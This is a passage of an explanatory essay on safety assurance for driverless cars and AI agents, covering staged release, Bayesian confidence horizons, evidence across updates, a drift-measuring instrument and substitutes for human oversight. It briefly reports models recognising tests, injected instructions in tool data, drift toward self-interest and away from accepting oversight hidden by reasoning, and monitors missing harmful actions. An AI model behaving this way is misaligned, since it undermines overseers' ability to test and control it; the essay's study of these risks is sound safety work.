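A perfect review is worthwhile only if about half of the applicants are dangerous, and a review that catches half of the dangerous ones is worthwhile only if two thirds are. If that weaker review takes one month, it is worthwhile when a quarter of the applicants are dangerous. So for cars, the speed of the review matters a great deal, and the quality of the evidence matters less than one might expect. These calculations omit the benefit that companies prepare better when they know somebody will check. They also assume a full-sized fleet from the first day, although a company that starts with fifty cars puts far fewer people at risk.

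For AI agents, both sides of the inequality are harder to estimate. Nobody has measured how much harm a good agent prevents, so for now the loss from delay is mostly convenience and revenue. Harm from a bad agent may go unnoticed for longer than a crash does, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Both problems strengthen the case for checking before release. But a check is less likely to catch problems in a model that recognises tests, and many models would no longer be among the most capable by the end of a six-month review.

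Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is a reason to want even an imperfect review. A reviewer can notice that a company has given its agent an unrestricted shell, or has never tested it against prompt injection, without having to predict rare failures. Such reviews are also quick when ordinary software enforces the agent's limits. An engineer could probably inspect the refund agent's payment service in a few days.

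## What can a limited release add, and does the evidence survive an update?

A developer can first release a system on a small scale, for example by putting fifty cars on the road or giving an agent to a hundred customers, and expand the release as long as nothing goes wrong. A limited release exposes the system to its real operational profile, including situations that nobody thought of. It also tests the conclusions of the inspection, which may have been wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment before operation can fail.

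Even a small doubt about an inspection can matter more than its result. Strigini (2025) considers a system with a proof that it fails on only one mission in 10 million. If the proof has a 90% chance of being right, and the system fails once in 100 missions if the proof is wrong, the overall chance of failure is about one in 1,000 per mission. A thousand missions without a failure would reduce that estimate to about one in 7 million, because a system that fails once in 100 missions would almost certainly have failed by then. They would be little evidence against a failure rate of one in 100,000.

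### How far does a clean record reach?

Suppose we know nothing about a system's failure probability $p$ and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing, averaged over all these values, is $1/(n+1)$. After $n$ clean trials, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is therefore

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

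When $m=n$, this is about one half, which agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's even odds for hours of running. If a hundred cars have driven for a month without a serious crash, the chance of a second month without one is about one half. If a thousand cars drive in the second month, the chance falls to about one in 11. A company that wants a 95% chance of a month without a serious crash can drive only a nineteenth of the distance its cars have covered so far. If it keeps to that limit every month, the total distance takes more than 13 months to double.

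The chance of doubling the total without a failure is about one half, whether the developer does it in one month or in small steps over thirteen. Small steps help because the developer can stop after the first failure. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 tasks, far more often than its developer expects. If customers give it 10 million tasks on the first day, it makes about 10,000 errors. If the developer instead allows 1,000 tasks on the first day, 10,000 on the second and 100,000 on the third, and stops at the end of any day with an error, the agent makes about five errors on average. This works only if somebody notices the errors the same day.

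### Starting from what inspection established

Treating every failure probability as equally likely is too pessimistic for a system that has passed an inspection, since it gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The developer states a prior confidence $P$ that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. For the remaining $1-P$, the method uses the failure rate $q$ that gives the worst prediction. The chance of $m$ more clean trials is then at least

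$$\min_q\ \frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

The worst case is an intermediate $q$, because a system with a high $q$ would probably have failed already and one with a very low $q$ will probably get through the next period too. If $P$ is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the past one, the worst-case $q$ is about one failure in $2.7n$ trials, and the chance of no failure in the next period is still at least 94%.

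Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that a record supports. The table shows the prior confidence a developer needs for a 95% chance of no mishap within that horizon.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed | Calendar time, as a multiple of time so far, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |
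| 1 | 82% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 9 |

With a multiple of 5 and a fleet of constant size, two clean months support another ten. If a factory instead adds the same number of cars every month, total operation grows with the square of time. The fleet then reaches six times its present total after $\sqrt{6}\approx2.45$ times as long as it has been running, so the horizon is 1.45 times the period so far. Raising production shortens the horizon further. In one example, a company quadruples production after five years, which cuts its horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the horizon takes three more clean years to return to 7.2. Raising production in stages makes the drop smaller.

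Software can spread much faster than cars. If an agent's total use doubles every month, new use reaches five times the past total in 2.6 months, so a multiple of 5 gives a horizon of 2.6 months however long the clean record is. If the developer runs a pilot of a million tasks and then opens the agent to customers who give it 10 million a day, the horizon is half a day. A pilot also attracts few attackers, so it provides little evidence about the attacks that will follow once the agent is popular.

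A driverless truck in a mine could plausibly have a substantial chance of being free of dangerous faults, but a car in city traffic could not. For city cars, Bishop and colleagues apply the method only to the first test vehicles, which drive so little that an acceptably safe car would almost certainly not crash. In their example, the developer is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during the trial. That allows further driving of up to three times the distance the cars have already covered. The developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If all goes well, those nine can continue for another 4.3 months.

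A single mishap destroys all the confidence built up this way, because it shows that the system has a dangerous fault. This is reasonable early on, since a car that meets the target of one accident per 100 million km has only a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000 km. But even a car that meets the target will eventually crash, and the method cannot yet handle the period when a fleet has had only a few accidents.

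Airliners may already enter service on similar reasoning. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that an aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and up to a billion flights in its lifetime. Those tests cannot justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but together with a careful design review they may justify six months of service with a small fleet. Six months without a failure then support another six with a larger fleet. Rushby and his colleagues offer this as a theory of why certification works and propose asking certifiers whether it is plausible.

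### Who agreed to the experiment?

A limited release still puts at risk people who never agreed to take part. Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* calls driverless cars on the freeway an experiment "that few of us have consented to join". The people who encounter the first cars face the greatest risk per mile, because any dangerous fault has yet to be found. In a pilot of an AI agent, the people who receive its emails have not accepted the risk, even if the customers have.

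Defenders reply that some dangers appear only in real traffic. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) mentions that one of Google's cars met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, a scene no plausible simulation would have included. It argues that companies should share their data with the public, who bear part of the risk. AustriaTech's *Code of Practice* allows tests on public roads if their design minimises the risk, or if the research question can be answered only on public roads. Requiring both conditions would protect bystanders better.

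The need for road testing justifies some exposure, but the amount should depend on what the company already knows. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, argue that a manufacturer needs grounds for confidence before it has observed extensive safe driving. The company has an incentive to overstate that confidence. If it claims 92% confidence when the evidence supports only 50%, it allows itself 25 times too much driving. This is a good reason for somebody outside the company to check the figure before the first cars go out and to see the data afterwards.

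### Carrying evidence over an update

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under that rule, the old version's record no longer counts after any update. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) suggest in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this may be too strict, because small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do. They let an assessor use the old version's record if the assessor can also justify a stated confidence that the new version is no worse.

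That confidence might rest on the removal of a known fault, a better development method or an additional safety monitor. None of these makes improvement certain, so the assessor should look at how often similar updates have made things worse. If 2 of a company's last 40 updates did so, 95% confidence would be reasonable. Waymo's August 2025 release, which caused cars to pass stopped school buses, would count as an update that made things worse.

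Suppose the assessor is again 90% confident that each version of a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% confident that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers. If there is no old version, the car must drive 75 million miles without a death. (This is higher than the earlier figure of 69 million because we round the human death rate down to one per 100 million miles here.) If the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, Salako and colleagues' formula gives the following distances.

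| Miles without a death, old version | Miles without a death needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old version's record can reduce the new driving required by more than three quarters, but beyond 460 million miles it starts to count against the new version. This is because the assessor has not specified how safe each version might be in the 5% of cases where the update made the car worse. The most pessimistic possibility is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just over the limit. A very long clean record makes this possibility more likely because it suggests that the old version was almost perfect. An assessor who gets this result should try to justify a fuller statement, such as how much worse the update could plausibly have made the car. If confidence in the improvement is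 only 80%, the old record does not reduce the new driving required.

A change of season, like a move to a new city, raises the question of how much earlier driving evidence still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less. The paper leaves software updates for future work.

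A developer should not postpone an urgent repair to preserve a clean record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, and notes that not updating may be riskier if the system has a critical flaw. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety arguments that developers keep revising during operation, using "safety performance indicators" to monitor whether each claim still holds. For the taxi company's school-bus case, one indicator would be how often cars contact a remote assistant about a bus. If it rises above one in ten, the company is operating outside the conditions its safety case covers.

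### An agent can change while its model stays the same

A car's behaviour depends mostly on software that its maker controls, but an agent's owner can change how the agent behaves without modifying the model, sometimes without realising it. These examples use the shop's refund agent.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The owner tells the agent to be generous before Christmas |
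| Tools | The order system starts to show customers' notes, where an attacker can hide instructions |
| Memory | The agent saves a false note about the returns policy and follows it for months |
| Users | An advertising campaign brings in customers with different requests |
| Settings | The owner turns off step-by-step reasoning to save money |

After any of these changes, the 30,000 clean test requests are evidence about a different agent or a different mix of requests. The owner also can't easily argue that the new arrangement is no worse, since one new sentence in the instructions can affect every conversation. The owner can rerun the old requests after changing the instructions, tools or settings, and can give the test agent a copy of the current memory, but old requests don't show how the agent will treat new kinds of customers. The payment service's $200 limit still applies after all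 five changes.

The model itself may also change without the owner knowing. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) notes that providers update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

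### Measuring drift

Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, measures changes in a model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies in behavior. It uses 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs, and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests. A second model classifies the answers, and the instrument compares the share of good answers before and after a change.

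To measure how much the results vary by chance, Kaplan gave each of 40 model configurations the self-interest questions twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected from chance alone. Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. This was about 3 points at best and up to 11 in less favourable cases for self-interest, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions.

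Kaplan created drift on purpose by fine-tuning two small open models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how its share of good answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
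| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing, although the model's internal activations had shifted. A user who turned reasoning off to save time would have got a much worse model. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning on and off. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide about half as much of the drift as real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning cannot fully explain the effect.

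These results come from two small models and deliberate fine-tuning, so they don't show how much drift ordinary updates cause. The questions also look like test questions. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out. A result that shows no drift can rule out a broad change of character, but the instrument is far too coarse to detect a new rare fault. If an update made an agent delete the wrong files once in 1,000 tasks instead of once in a million, the change would be 0.1 points, a thirtieth of the smallest drift the instrument can reliably detect.

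### What can replace the person who watches?

The usual substitutes for a person who approves each action take effect at different times.

| Substitute | What it can stop in time | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit in ordinary software | Any action beyond the limit | Harm within the limit |
| An automatic monitor | Harmful actions that it recognises | Harmful actions that it misses |
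| The power to halt the system | Further harm, once somebody raises the alarm | Everything before the alarm |
| Rollback to the previous version | Further harm from a bad update | Harm already done, and faults that both versions share |
| Incident reports | Repetition of a known kind of harm | The first cases, and harm that nobody notices |

Monitors come closest to doing the watching person's job, but their quality is hard to establish. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular car it monitors. A developer who updates the car or the agent therefore has to measure the monitor again, even if the monitor is the same. Salako and Muhammad point out that once a monitor has made a car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct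 the other outcome from the logs, usually in simulation. With an agent, they can run the blocked command on a copy of the computer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

How much a halt or rollback achieves depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem. If an agent handles $v$ tasks an hour, causes harm in a share $\lambda$ of them, and runs for $D$ hours before somebody stops it, the expected number of harmful actions is

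$$v\lambda D.$$

Suppose an agent performs 10 million tasks a day, and an update makes it cause harm in one of every 10,000. If the developer takes six hours to notice, the agent will have taken about 250 harmful actions. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would reduce that to an average of 2.5, although the developer might take longer to notice so few cases. Rolling back restores a version that already has a track record, which counts as evidence again as long as the agent's tools and users have not changed.

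Incident reports work well in aviation, where severe incidents must go to the authorities for analysis. Bishop and colleagues point out that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades that such schemes have operated. Crews and passengers usually know when something has gone badly wrong, but harm from an agent can go unnoticed, so developers need to search logs for it as well as wait for complaints.

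Some harms cannot be undone after a review finds them. Halting an agent does not retrieve a leaked password or restore files that had no backup, and a software update does not help a pedestrian who is already injured. Protection against these harms has to work beforehand, through a fixed limit, a monitor or a delay that leaves time to cancel. A developer can also ask a person to approve only the irreversible actions, which means far fewer prompts. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so the other protections are still needed.
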